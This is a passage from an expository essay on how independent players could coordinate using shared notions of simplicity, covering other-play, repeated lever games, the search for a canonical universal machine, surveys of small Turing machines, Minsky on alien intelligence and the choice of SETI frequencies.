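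Hu and colleagues also gave a proof that no learning rule does better if both designers adopt it. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in that proof, which assumes that only one strategy achieves the best other-play score. To examine this, they define a label-free coordination game between the agents' designers:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the same problem, with the players, actions and observations numbered in an independent random order.
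2. Each uses a learning algorithm to produce a full plan for all the players.
3. A referee translates the plans back into the original problem, takes one player's part from each, and scores the result.

The task is to find one algorithm to recommend to every designer. Other-play can fail at this in the game with two levers and two rounds, where repeating and switching are equally good plans for staying matched. An algorithm that learns each plan half the time averages 0 points instead of 0.5. Other-play can't prevent this because both plans achieve the best possible other-play score.

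The plans "the same lever twice" and "one lever and then the other" are not symmetric, unlike two identical levers, because a relabelling applies to both rounds at once and can never turn one plan into the other. The players can describe the difference without naming a lever, so they need only a rule for choosing between the plans. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function, which ranks the best plans without using labels and always puts the same one first, apart from relabelling.

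Other-play with such a tie-breaking function is provably optimal. Whatever algorithm the designers use, the random numbering makes their agents effectively play a plan that treats symmetric options alike, and no such plan can beat the best other-play score. The tie-breaking function ensures that the designers reach that score by leading them all to the same plan.

Their working version shows how arbitrary the function can be. It first removes names from each record of play by numbering the levers from 0 in order of first appearance. Pulling lever 7 twice becomes 0, 0, while pulling lever 7 and then lever 2 becomes 0, 1. A neural network with random weights then converts each record into a number, and the method selects the plan with the highest average. In their experiments, this brought independently trained agents close to the best possible score. But a network with different weights might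 score switching higher than repeating, so the designers have to use the same weights, much as players who rank options by program length have to use the same machine.

A shared bias towards simplicity might make the tie-breaker less arbitrary, but Treutlein and colleagues also object that in some games the best-scoring plan in the label-free problem is one that no sensible stranger would rely on. In one example, two players try to match on one of two levers over two rounds, and the first player has an unrelated task in a third round. That task makes the players distinguishable. If they miss in the first round, they are sure to match in the second if the player with the extra task switches levers and the other stays, or the other way round. But if each expects to be the one who switches, they both switch and miss again. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random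 after a miss, but no optimal solution to the label-free problem does that, because choosing at random scores less than a plan in which one particular player always switches.

### How a first miss helps

Repeated play can create a difference between identical options. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies repeated coordination games in which players use precedents as focal points. Suppose two players try to pull the same one of ten identical levers in each round, and each can see which lever the other pulled. In the first round they can only guess, and nine times out of ten they choose different levers. Those two levers then differ from the other eight because they have been pulled. Both players understand "one of the two levers we pulled" in the same way, whatever each calls the levers.

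They should therefore choose at random between those two, which gives them a 1/2 chance of matching in each later round. (Each moving to the other's lever would only make them miss again.) An event with a 1/2 chance takes two rounds on average, so the average wait for the first match is

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 rounds

Pairs guessing blindly take ten rounds on average to match. After five rounds, about 6% of pairs using the marked levers would still not have matched, compared with 59% of pairs guessing blindly.

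The number of levers affects how soon the players can be sure of matching. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes the solution for three levers. If the players pull different levers in the first round, exactly one lever remains that nobody has pulled, so both pull it in the second round and are certain to match. The averages below follow from the same kind of calculation.

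| Levers | After a first miss, both players should choose | Average rounds to first match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | either lever at random | 2 |
| 3 | the lever nobody pulled | 1.67 |
| 4 | at random within one pair, pulled or unpulled | 2.5 |
| 10 | at random between the two pulled levers | 2.8 |

Matching is easier with three levers than with two because a miss leaves exactly one lever unpulled, and both players can choose it next. With four, a miss leaves two pulled levers and two unpulled ones, and the players have a 1/2 chance of matching if they both choose from the same pair. The average of 2.5 tries assumes that they do, which isn't guaranteed.

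Players can also have trouble staying matched. If they match on their first try with ten levers, they can repeat that choice, since they have no sure way of switching together. But if they miss first and then match on one of the two marked levers, they could either stay there or both move to the other marked lever. Goyal and Janssen conclude that, for most numbers of levers, this approach only postpones the coordination problem, since the players need an existing convention to choose between equally good ways of continuing.

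Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a game of this kind, with five levers and ten rounds. They shuffled each player's numbering once at the start, so players could not coordinate by choosing "lever 1". Paired with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 points out of 10 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08. Random guessing would average 2. Players would average about 8.4 if they could see each other's choices, chose at random between the two marked levers after a miss, and kept the same lever once they matched.

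Even "stay put" relies on a shared way of describing the levers over time. Goyal and Janssen imagine a player who calls her two options TOP and BOTTOM, while her partner calls his TOTTOM and BOP. TOTTOM means TOP until a certain date and BOTTOM afterwards, and BOP means the reverse. If they match just before that date and each then repeats the same action under their own labels, they fail to match, and each can accuse the other of having changed.

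This is an odd way to talk, but a formal theory can have the same difficulty. Treutlein and colleagues applied Harsanyi and Selten's theory to a game with ten levers and two rounds, in which a match earns 1 point and a miss loses 1. The theory splits each player into a separate agent for every situation that might arise, and a symmetry may rename the second-round levers without renaming the first-round ones, so "the lever we just matched on" doesn't identify any lever in the second round. Under the theory, players who have just matched choose at random among all ten levers and lose 0.8 points on average, when repeating their choice would earn them 1.

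Harsanyi and Selten's framework therefore has too many symmetries for this game, while other-play has too few to choose between repeating and switching when there are only two levers. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether a definition in between would let players use everything they have in common without a tie-breaker.

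## Attempts to single out one universal machine

If the options differ in ways that both players can describe, players with the same reference machine will rank them the same way. If one universal machine were canonical, they wouldn't need to agree on a machine beforehand. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one non-arbitrarily, but others have tried.

### The smallest machine

One candidate is the universal machine with the smallest set of rules. A Turing machine's rules form a table with one entry for each combination of internal state and symbol under the head. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In 1956 Claude Shannon showed that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, or only two symbols if it has enough states.

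Researchers have since looked for the smallest combinations of states and symbols that are enough for a universal machine. The table lists the best that Yurii Rogozhin, Manfred Kudlek, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods had found by 2009. Its last column allows log₂(2 × states × symbols) bits for each entry in a machine's transition table.

| States | Symbols | Entries | Bits to write out the rules |
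|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 177 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 155 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 134 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 141 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 134 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 155 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 222 |

The machine in the top row is smallest if we count symbols, the one in the bottom row is smallest if we count states, and two machines tie if we count entries. Rogozhin's machine with four states and six symbols uses only 22 of its 24 entries, so it would rank first if we used a different measure and counted only the entries each machine uses.

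Which machine is smallest also depends on what "universal" means. The machines in the table start with a tape that is blank except for a finite input. Neary and Woods found a machine with only 8 entries that can run any program if the tape starts with a pattern that repeats forever on each side of the input. In 2007 Alex Smith won a $25,000 prize for proving that two states and three symbols, or 6 entries, are enough. But that machine's tape has to start with an infinite pattern that never repeats, and some computer scientists objected to calling it universal.

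A tiny machine may also be unsuitable for measuring description length. Suppose a machine can run any program, but only if every bit of the program appears twice on the tape. It needs about 2,000 bits to describe a typical record of 1,000 coin tosses, and about two million for a record of a million tosses. The extra length grows with the record, so the invariance theorem doesn't hold for this machine. The smallest known machines keep their tables short by requiring elaborate encodings of their input. Using one as a reference machine would require an added rule for encoding programs, which the table's size doesn't include.

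Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes three meanings of "universal", from weakest to strictest:

- The machine can print any string if it gets the right input.
- For every other machine there is some fixed fraction, and the first machine gives each string at least that fraction of the probability that the other gives it.
- The machine can run any other machine's programs once they have the right prefix.

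A machine that copies its input to its output needs only one state and is universal in the weakest sense. But it gives a run of n zeros a probability of 2^(−n), while a machine that prints zeros whatever its input gives the same run a probability of 1. As n grows, the copier's probability falls below any fixed positive fraction of the other machine's, so the copier isn't universal in either of the stricter senses.

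### Minimal languages

A programming language can serve as a reference machine, so one could look for the language with the fewest basic elements. Combinatory logic builds every program from two operations, K and S. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs x, y and z, applies x to z and y to z, then applies the first result to the second. The lambda calculus has only variables, function definitions and function applications.

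The computer scientist John Tromp designed compact binary codes for combinatory logic and lambda calculus. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reports that a universal program in combinatory logic takes only 425 bits. In binary lambda calculus, an interpreter for the language written in the language itself takes little more than 200 bits.

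Even among languages this small, which of two options is simpler can depend on the language. Suppose the options come in a fixed order, and each player chooses the shorter of the programs "take the first" and "take the second". The table below shows the codes, worked out by hand, and also includes Iota, a language with a single operation by the linguist Chris Barker.

| Language | "Take the first" | "Take the second" | Shorter |
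|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | 00 | 10100 | the first, by 3 bits |
| Iota | 0101011 | 01011 | the second, by 2 bits |
| Binary lambda calculus | 0000110 | 000010 | the second, by 1 bit |
| The same, numbering variables from the outside | 000010 | 0000110 | the first, by 1 bit |

In combinatory logic, "take the first" is K, which has the code 00, and "take the second" is S applied to K. Iota's one operation applies its input to S and then to K. Building "take the first" from this operation produces "take the second" as an intermediate step. Iota has the fewest operations of these languages, but explaining its operation requires both S and K.

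The last two rows describe the same calculus. Tromp's code refers to a variable by counting outwards from where it appears, so the most recently introduced variable gets the shortest code. Counting inwards from the outermost function works equally well and reverses the result.

Leonid Levin had a more modest goal in 1977. According to Bauwens and colleagues, he proposed a specific measure of complexity and thought that some version of it might differ from other natural measures by no more than several tens of bits. Levin wrote that reducing the arbitrariness to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of what "naturalness" means. Players choosing between two levers need this greater precision. Chaitin later built a specific machine based on the programming language LISP, but Bauwens and colleagues know of no essential use that anyone else has made of either proposal.

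They also show how to tailor a machine to a purpose. Suppose a mathematician often needs some function A and wants it to add very little to a description. Starting from a universal machine U, define a new machine W by

W(1p) = U(p)

W(0p) = A(W(p))

On W, applying A to an object adds at most 1 bit to its description length, and no object's shortest description is more than 1 bit longer than on U. The same method can produce a machine on which applying any of a hundred chosen functions adds at most 10 bits. This is useful for proofs that need small constants, but which machine keeps the constants small depends on the functions chosen.

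### Groups of machines with short translators

Marcus Hutter's proposal doesn't require choosing a single machine. It assumes that any two natural machines have short translators for each other's programs. If "short" means at most 100 bits, the description length of any object differs by at most 100 bits between any two of these machines.

However, many groups of machines meet the 100-bit limit. Given one such group and a string s of a million random bits, we can build another by changing every machine so that, before it prints a string of exactly a million bits, it flips each bit in a position where s has a 1. If a translator let one of the original machines run another's programs, the same translator works for the altered versions, because both now flip the same bits. The altered group therefore meets the limit as well as the original does.

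The two groups give very different complexities for the same strings. On the original machines, a million zeros have a short program and s needs about a million bits. On the altered machines, the program that used to print the zeros prints s, and the zeros need about a million bits. We would call the altered machines contrived because they contain a long random string, but the original machines are hard to describe when measured on the altered ones. Each choice of s gives another group, so a limit on translators inside a group doesn't determine which group to use.

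A group's boundary is also hard to draw. Suppose 80-bit translators exist between machines A and B, and between B and C. Combining them guarantees a translator of at most 160 bits between A and C. If translators within a group can be at most 100 bits long, A and B can form a group, and so can B and C, but all three together may not.

### A random walk among machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looks for a way to tell contrived machines from natural ones without choosing a reference machine. A machine with a million random bits built in needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but an ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. Perhaps contrived machines in general are the ones that are hard for others to imitate.

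Müller defines a random walk to turn this idea into a probability for each machine. After a machine reads one bit, it processes the rest of its input as some machine would process a whole input, and the walk moves to that machine. For example, if U runs V's programs when they follow the prefix 110, then reading 1, 1 and 0 takes the walk from U to V in three steps. From any universal machine, at least one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine. If both do, a coin toss decides between them, and if only one does, the walk goes there.

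If this walk had a stationary distribution, each machine would get a fixed share of the visits in the long run, wherever the walk started. Those shares could serve as weights for averaging all the machines' Solomonoff priors, and the average wouldn't depend on a choice of machine. As a toy example, suppose there are only two machines, and at each step the walk moves from the contrived machine to the ordinary one with probability 1/2, and back with probability one in a million. In the long run, the walk must make as many moves in one direction as in the other, so it visits the ordinary machine 500,000 times as often.

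A commenter on the forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* similarly suggested treating the length of an interpreter as the distance between two languages and letting probability flow around the resulting space. Another replied that this resembled finding a stationary distribution, but couldn't tell whether one would exist.

Müller's walk on all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The proof uses an infinite sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Machine Mₙ first reads n bits. If they are all 0, it then behaves like a universal machine U. Otherwise, it behaves like Mₙ₊₁. Every Mₙ is universal because it can run any program for U when that program is preceded by n zeros.

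The walk leaves the sequence at M₁ with probability 1/2, at M₂ with probability 1/4, at M₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. These chances shrink so quickly that the walk may never leave. The probability of staying forever is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/16) × ... = 0.2887...

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least this probability of never returning. Since every universal machine can imitate every other, the walk can reach M₁ from anywhere. In the long run it drifts away from every machine, and the share of visits to each one tends to zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine mostly runs slightly modified copies of itself.

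Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. We can construct such a set by choosing a reset word, such as 01, and a suitable home machine, then modifying every machine so that it restarts as the home machine whenever the reset word appears in its input. From any machine, the walk then has at least a 1/4 chance of being at the home machine two steps later, so it can't drift away forever. In the long run, at least a quarter of all visits are to the home machine. But that is because somebody chose it as home, and two players who chose different home machines or reset words would generally get different distributions.

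### Renaming the outputs

Müller also has a more general argument. Any computable rule for shuffling strings, such as one that swaps the strings for lever 3 and lever 7, can be applied to everything the machines print. If machine A turned into machine B after reading a 0, the altered A turns into the altered B. The walk therefore has the same shape, and any stationary distribution carries over. If lever 3 originally had a probability of 0.02 and lever 7 had 0.01, the altered machines swap those probabilities, and nothing about the walk favours either set of machines.

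If a shuffle of the strings leaves the set of machines unchanged as a whole, the set's stationary distribution must give the same probability to any two strings the shuffle swaps. Every shuffle leaves the set of all universal machines unchanged, so each string would need the same probability as infinitely many others. Infinitely many equal positive numbers can't add up to 1, so this is a second proof that the full set has no stationary distribution.

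The pattern of which machines can imitate which can't single out one universal machine. The shuffles of output strings are symmetries of this pattern, so it could single out a machine only if every shuffle left that machine unchanged. But a universal machine can print every string, so swapping two output strings always produces a different machine. This argument closely resembles the one that a rule using only a game's structure must treat identical levers alike.

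Müller interprets a shuffle as a renaming of the things the strings stand for. For example, we could describe a box of gas in bits by listing the positions of the particles first and then their velocities, or the other way round. The same state of the gas gets a different string under each scheme, and possibly a different complexity. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants from description length must fail because of this ambiguity.

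For options with arbitrary codes, such as numbered levers, that conclusion is convincing as long as the method treats renamed machines alike. It doesn't cover methods that distinguish between them, such as counting the entries in a machine's rule table. Renaming the outputs may require extra rules to swap them, so counting entries can favour one machine over its renamed copies. We would then have to justify counting that way.

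The options can also be renamed in fewer ways when they are themselves strings. Suppose both players know which string results from joining any two strings end to end. The only renamings that preserve these results are the one that changes nothing and the one that swaps 0 and 1 throughout. The players can then tell 0000 from 0110, but they can't tell 0000 from 1111 unless they also agree on which symbol is which.

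### Averaging over every machine

Averaging over all universal machines might seem to cancel out their individual biases. Young studies averages of the form

P(x) = H(U₁) P₁(x) + H(U₂) P₂(x) + H(U₃) P₃(x) + ...

where P₁ is the Solomonoff prior on machine U₁, H(U₁) is the weight of that machine, and so on. The weights are all positive and add up to at most 1.

The result depends on the weights. Suppose one machine gives lever 3 a probability of 0.6 and lever 7 a probability of 0.1, and a second machine does the reverse. If the first machine has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, the weighted average is 0.45 for lever 3 and 0.25 for lever 7. If the weights are swapped, lever 7 gets 0.45 and lever 3 gets 0.25. Equal weights would give a tie, but infinitely many machines can't have equal positive weights that sum to 1.

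Young proves that averaging doesn't narrow down the possible priors. Every such average is the Solomonoff prior on some universal machine, and every Solomonoff prior is an average over all the universal machines with suitable weights. To reproduce a given prior, we can put nearly all the weight on another prior that is very close to it and spread the rest over all the machines. Young shows that we can always choose the nearby prior to make up for whatever the spread-out weight adds. So if some universal machine puts lever 7 first, some average that includes every universal machine does too.

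Including machines that aren't universal in the average also leaves the class of possible priors unchanged. This helps because no algorithm can identify all the universal ones. Young infers that if some machines are especially good for induction, averaging with arbitrary weights can't isolate them. The weights can improve with experience, since machines that predict a dataset well gain weight relative to the others, but two strangers with no shared data have only their starting weights.

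### Stricter requirements

Another way to narrow the choice is to define a universal machine more strictly. Bauwens and colleagues compare two common definitions. A machine is *optimal* if its description lengths exceed any other machine's by at most a constant. It is *universal*, in the stricter sense, if it can run any other machine's programs when they are preceded by a prefix fixed for that machine. Every universal machine is optimal, but an optimal machine that accepts only programs with an even number of bits isn't universal.

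The stricter definition excludes some machines but no way of measuring description length, because for every optimal machine there is a universal one that gives every object exactly the same length. In the basic version of the theory, where programs needn't be self-delimiting, the proof reuses programs that are never the shortest for their output. Any program that begins with a long enough run of zeros is one of these, because we could shorten it by replacing the zeros with a brief statement of how many there are. We can therefore reassign all the programs that begin with, say, 500 zeros to run some other universal machine. If the run of zeros is long enough, no shortest description changes, and the altered machine can now run any other machine.

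They prove a corresponding result for self-delimiting programs. They also mention that, in the basic version, some universal machines give only even description lengths and others only odd ones. On a machine with only even lengths, two options either tie or differ by at least 2 bits, so whether two options can differ by exactly 1 bit depends on the machine.

Sterkenburg raises a more basic doubt about the search for a natural machine by asking whether short programs have a special role in Solomonoff's theory at all. When fair coin tosses supply the program's bits, every ten-bit program has a probability of 1/1,024. If the coin instead gives 0 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 0s has a probability of about 0.35 and a program of ten 1s has a probability of one in ten billion, so length alone no longer determines how probable a program is.

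Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin produces exactly the same class of priors as the fair one. So does any other computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. We can also write these priors as weighted averages of simpler predictors, without mentioning programs.

Sterkenburg argues that these priors predict well because each gives every rival at least a fixed share of the weight. They all have this property however we write them, so the theory provides no way to determine which is best. Sterkenburg allows that someone might have an independent argument for a most natural machine, but thinks it would look suspiciously like an argument for a particular bias. Players in a coordination game could accept a bias if they were sure to share it, but they have no reason from the theory to expect that.

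### The best code for a given model

Statisticians have found one setting in which there is a unique best code, without any universal machine. The original form of minimum description length (MDL) requires a code for hypotheses, but a later version, refined MDL, can use a single code for an entire model class, a family of probability distributions such as "a coin with any fixed bias".

The code works as follows. For each possible sequence, find the distribution in the class that gives it the highest probability. Then add up those highest probabilities over all the sequences, and divide each one by the total. This is the normalised maximum likelihood. For two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias:

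| Sequence | Best-fitting chance of heads | Highest probability | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Heads, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| Tails, heads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 1 |

Ignoring rounding, the code for heads-heads takes log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.32 bits. Someone who knew in advance which bias would fit best could encode heads-heads in 0 bits, so not knowing adds 1.32 bits. Heads-tails takes 3.32 bits, compared with 2 using the best-fitting bias, so not knowing adds 1.32 bits there too, as it does for the other two sequences.

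Yuri Shtarkov showed in 1987 that this code is the only one with the smallest worst-case excess length. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so any other set of them must give at least one sequence a lower probability than this code does, and the excess on that sequence is more than 1.32 bits. Two players who start with the same model class and want to minimise the worst-case excess will therefore arrive at the same probabilities without a shared reference machine.

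But they still can't choose between heads-heads and tails-tails, because swapping heads and tails leaves the class unchanged. If each player picks one of those two sequences at random, they match half the time. A different model class could break the tie, or create more ties:

| Model class | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed bias | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
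| Any fixed bias that doesn't favour tails | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| First toss fair, second repeats it with some fixed probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Heads-heads comes first in the middle row only because the class treats heads and tails differently. The players would have to share that class, and if it came from a preference for heads, they would have to share that preference too.

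Sometimes a problem supplies the class. If two players know from the rules of a game that a coin of unknown bias produced the data, they know which row to use. Otherwise they could try to choose the class with the shortest total description, but this requires a code for the classes. Statisticians usually compare a short list of classes and treat them equally, which works for people who already have the same list. For some common classes, including normal distributions with any mean, the total in the calculation is infinite, and the statistician has to restrict the range to get a code.

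### Using simplicity to choose the machine

The players already intend to choose the simplest convention, so they could also try to choose the simplest universal machine. Suppose they measure a machine's simplicity by the length of the translator needed to run its programs. A machine needs no translator to run its own programs, so c(U,U) = 0. It needs at least 1 bit to imitate any machine that behaves differently, because putting an empty translator in front of a program leaves its behaviour unchanged. Every universal machine therefore comes first in its own ranking, and players who start with different machines will each find that their own is simplest.

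They could compare U and V on a third machine, W. If imitating U on W takes 300 bits and imitating V takes 310, U would count as simpler. But a machine with a special command for V would reverse the result, so the players would need a reason to use W. Measuring the simplicity of W would take a fourth machine, and so on. Leike and Hutter ran into the same problem with short translators.

Counting the bits in a rule table does not fully avoid this problem, although anyone can do it by hand, because the count depends on how the table is written. The figure of 134 bits for a machine with four states and six symbols assumes one particular format. Listing only the entries that the machine uses, or giving common entries shorter codes, might change how the small machines rank. A code for rule tables is itself a language for describing machines, so choosing one raises the same question as choosing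 a reference machine, unless the players stipulate one.

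## How similarly independent machines rank simple things

Two players don't need a canonical machine if the machines they use rank the same option first. For short options, the margin condition can guarantee this only if the machines are nearly identical, but it might still be true of most machines people would build. Researchers can test this by running many machines and comparing their outputs.

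### Surveys of small machines

Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and their colleagues have done most of this work. They run every Turing machine of a certain size, universal or not, rather than choosing one of the known small universal machines, and rank strings by how many machines produce them.

*Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2011) covers all 18^8 = 11,019,960,576 Turing machines with four states and two symbols. Each machine starts on a blank tape. If it halts, its output is the string of 0s and 1s in the cells its head has visited. The share of halting runs that produce a given string is an estimate of the string's Solomonoff prior, and the negative logarithm of that share is an estimate of its description length.

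No algorithm can determine in general whether a machine will halt, but mathematicians have proved that any machine this small that halts does so within 107 steps. The whole survey took about nine days on a laptop.

In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues moved on to machines with five states, of which there are 22^10, or about 26.6 trillion. They saved time by working out some machines' outputs from those of their mirror images. Nobody then knew how long a five-state machine could run before halting, so they stopped each machine after 500 steps. When they let a sample of 12.3 billion machines run for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 more halted. The survey produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

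The rankings look sensible. Of the 128 seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 come first, then strings with one odd symbol at an end, such as 0000001, and then the alternating strings 0101010 and 1010101. Irregular strings such as 0001011 come last.

The order also changes little as the machines gain states. Both studies measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.98 between machines with three and four states, and 0.93 between machines with four and five. But any four-state machine is also a five-state machine that never enters its fifth state, and the researchers read the output the same way throughout. These figures compare one kind of machine with larger versions of itself, so we can't infer from them how a differently designed machine would rank things.

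### Ties at the top

A high correlation is also not quite what the players need, because they have to find a single winner. The table shows which strings came first in the four-state survey.

| Menu | Strings in first place | Share of outputs, each | Chance of matching if both pick one of these at random | Chance of matching if both guess blindly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1-bit strings | 0, 1 | 0.205 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
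| All 2-bit strings | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0.102 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All 3-bit strings | 000, 111 | 0.0188 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| All 4-bit strings | 0000, 1111 | 0.0025 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| All 7-bit strings | 0000000, 1111111 | 0.0000037 | 1/2 | 1/128 |

Simplicity helps on the longer menus but not on the first two. It never produces a single winner, because the researchers counted each machine's output on both a tape of 0s and a tape of 1s, so as not to favour either symbol. Swapping the two symbols throughout a machine's rules gives another machine in the survey, which prints the opposite string when it starts on the opposite tape. So every string ties with its opposite. Using only tapes of 0s would not force these ties, but the players would then have to agree on 0s.

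The gaps between strings that don't tie are small. The estimated description lengths of 000 and 001 are 5.74 and 5.79 bits, and all 128 seven-bit strings lie within a range of about 3.5 bits. Delahaye and Zenil argue that converting frequencies into description lengths adds the same constant to every string and so shouldn't affect the order. But Levin's theorem only limits the size of the discrepancy between the two measures, which can differ from string to string, so the conversion might change the order of strings that are only 0.05 bits apart.

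Even without ties, a rank correlation can be a poor guide to whether two players will coordinate. Suppose each player picks the option they rank simplest out of ten. If their rankings are identical except that the top two options are swapped, the correlation is 0.99, but they never match. They always match, despite a correlation of −0.45, if they agree on the simplest option and rank the other nine in opposite orders.

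### Turing machines and their rivals

A better test compares different kinds of machine. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. A tag system repeatedly removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end, depending on what it removed. Some machines of each kind are universal.

The group's first comparison, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), found the rankings from Turing machines and cellular automata "strongly correlated" despite "certain crossings", which are strings that change places between the two rankings. In *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), Delahaye and Zenil then compared 4,096 two-state Turing machines with the 256 simplest cellular automata. They merged each string with its mirror image and the string made by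 swapping its 0s and 1s, reasoning that all of these should be equally complex.

After merging, the rankings agreed perfectly for strings of two and three bits. The correlation was 0.94 for four bits, fell to 0.44 for six and was about 0.8 for nine to twelve. The perfect scores are limited evidence, because three-bit strings form only three groups, and two random rankings of three groups agree one time in six. At twelve bits, the comparison covers only 11 of 1,056 possible groups. Merging also hides ties, since players who agree that the group containing 000 and 111 comes first must still choose between the two.

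Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, kept the strings separate and added tag systems. They ran 2,000 machines of each kind and counted how often every string of four to seven bits appeared within the outputs. The rank correlations were much lower:

| Length of string | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
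|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 bits | 0.24 or 0.30 | 0.07 or 0.18 | 0.18 or 0.02 |
| 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 bits | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

(For five bits, the paper gives two different figures for each pair.)

The lack of merging explains only a little of this. If two rankings put the four-bit groups in the same order, shuffling the strings within each group could lower the correlation to about 0.93, but not to 0.37. The results apparently depend on the choice of machines, since this study used larger Turing machines and more complicated automata than the previous one.

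Closely related machines produce more similar rankings. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) compared Turing machines with several weaker kinds. Another measure of rank correlation levelled off below 0.9 for finite automata, which have no tape to write on. It could reach 1 for linear bounded automata, but these are just Turing machines with a limited tape.

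The strongest support for the proposal comes from options that stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped. In the repeated game with two levers, if 0 and 1 stand for the levers, keeping the same one for four rounds is 0000 or 1111, and changing every round is 0101 or 1010. The tie between 0000 and 1111 doesn't matter here because both describe the same option. Four-state Turing machines produce 0000 and 1111 about 1.3 times as often as 0101 and 1010, and the cellular automata in the 2009 study produce them more than ten times as often. Players using either kind of machine would therefore prefer to keep the same lever. On the Turing machines, though, the preference is only 0.4 bits, so a slightly different design might reverse it.

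Delahaye and Zenil conjecture that the rankings from Turing machines and cellular automata converge as the machines grow. They suggest calling a machine natural if it closely reproduces this common ranking, which would exclude a machine designed to rank strings very differently. If the conjecture is right, players would have a standard that doesn't depend on any single machine, though it would still depend on which kinds of machine count towards the common ranking. The tag systems suggest that this choice matters.

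### Ideas that everyone should meet

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky explored small machines decades earlier, for a different purpose. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that we could talk to aliens because any intelligence that searches through simple processes will find the same few useful ideas.

Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, had written out Turing machines one by one, starting with the smallest sets of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a basic form of counting.

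Minsky argues that useful ideas are sparse. There are few short descriptions, so an idea that needs only a few rules is unlikely to closely resemble another that needs as few. Anyone who starts with the simplest ideas and works up should find ordinary counting long before some strange alternative. Minsky calls these arguments "very weak" but thinks they might extend to ideas such as objects, causes and goals.

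Minsky illustrates how rigid arithmetic is by leaving out the number 4. Two plus two must then be 5, so 5 becomes even, as do 7 and 9. Once we repair everything else, we have ordinary arithmetic again, with different names for the numbers.

The example supports agreement on ideas, but it also shows that this agreement doesn't extend to notation. Aliens who write "5" for the number after three would agree with us about every sum, but they would pull a different lever if we both chose the one marked "5". A counting machine can likewise lengthen its string to the left or to the right, using 0s or 1s, and each version needs the same number of rules. So sparseness could help two players choose between counting and some far more complicated process, but not between two ways of writing the count.

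Minsky thinks sparseness also makes it unlikely that two people mean different things by "green" without realizing it, since one meaning would probably be much more complicated than the other. That seems too optimistic, because if your green and blue were the reverse of mine, neither arrangement would be more complicated.

Ordinary counting is not the only simple kind of arithmetic. Minsky considers treating 139 and 145 as the same number, which makes 6 equal to 0 and 4 + 5 equal to 3. Clocks and calendars use this kind of arithmetic, although Minsky dismisses such systems as useless for keeping track of real things. An intelligence that cared more about cycles than quantities might discover it first.

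### Choosing a frequency for strangers

The search for extraterrestrial signals is a real coordination problem between players who can't have communicated. The sender must choose a radio frequency, and the receiver must listen at the same one. In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, Cocconi and Morrison (1959) proposed 1,420 MHz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms naturally emit radio waves. They called it a "unique, objective standard of frequency" that every observer in the universe must know. Schelling cited their proposal as an example of a focal point.

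People have listened for aliens at 1,420 MHz, the frequency of the hydrogen line, which looks like a natural choice because hydrogen is the most common element. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2023) objects that radio astronomers would regard it as the worst frequency to use, because hydrogen throughout the galaxy emits and absorbs radio waves there, and any intelligent civilisation would keep the band clear for astronomy. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024), a proposal for a new message to the stars, describes the hydrogen line as ideal but rules it out because our own regulations reserve the band for radio astronomy.

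One way round the noise is to multiply the hydrogen frequency by a famous number, which would also show that the signal was artificial. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, review many such proposals, including a 1993 list of 55 candidate frequencies. A few of the multiples are:

| Multiple of the hydrogen frequency | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,420 MHz |
| √2 | 2,009 MHz |
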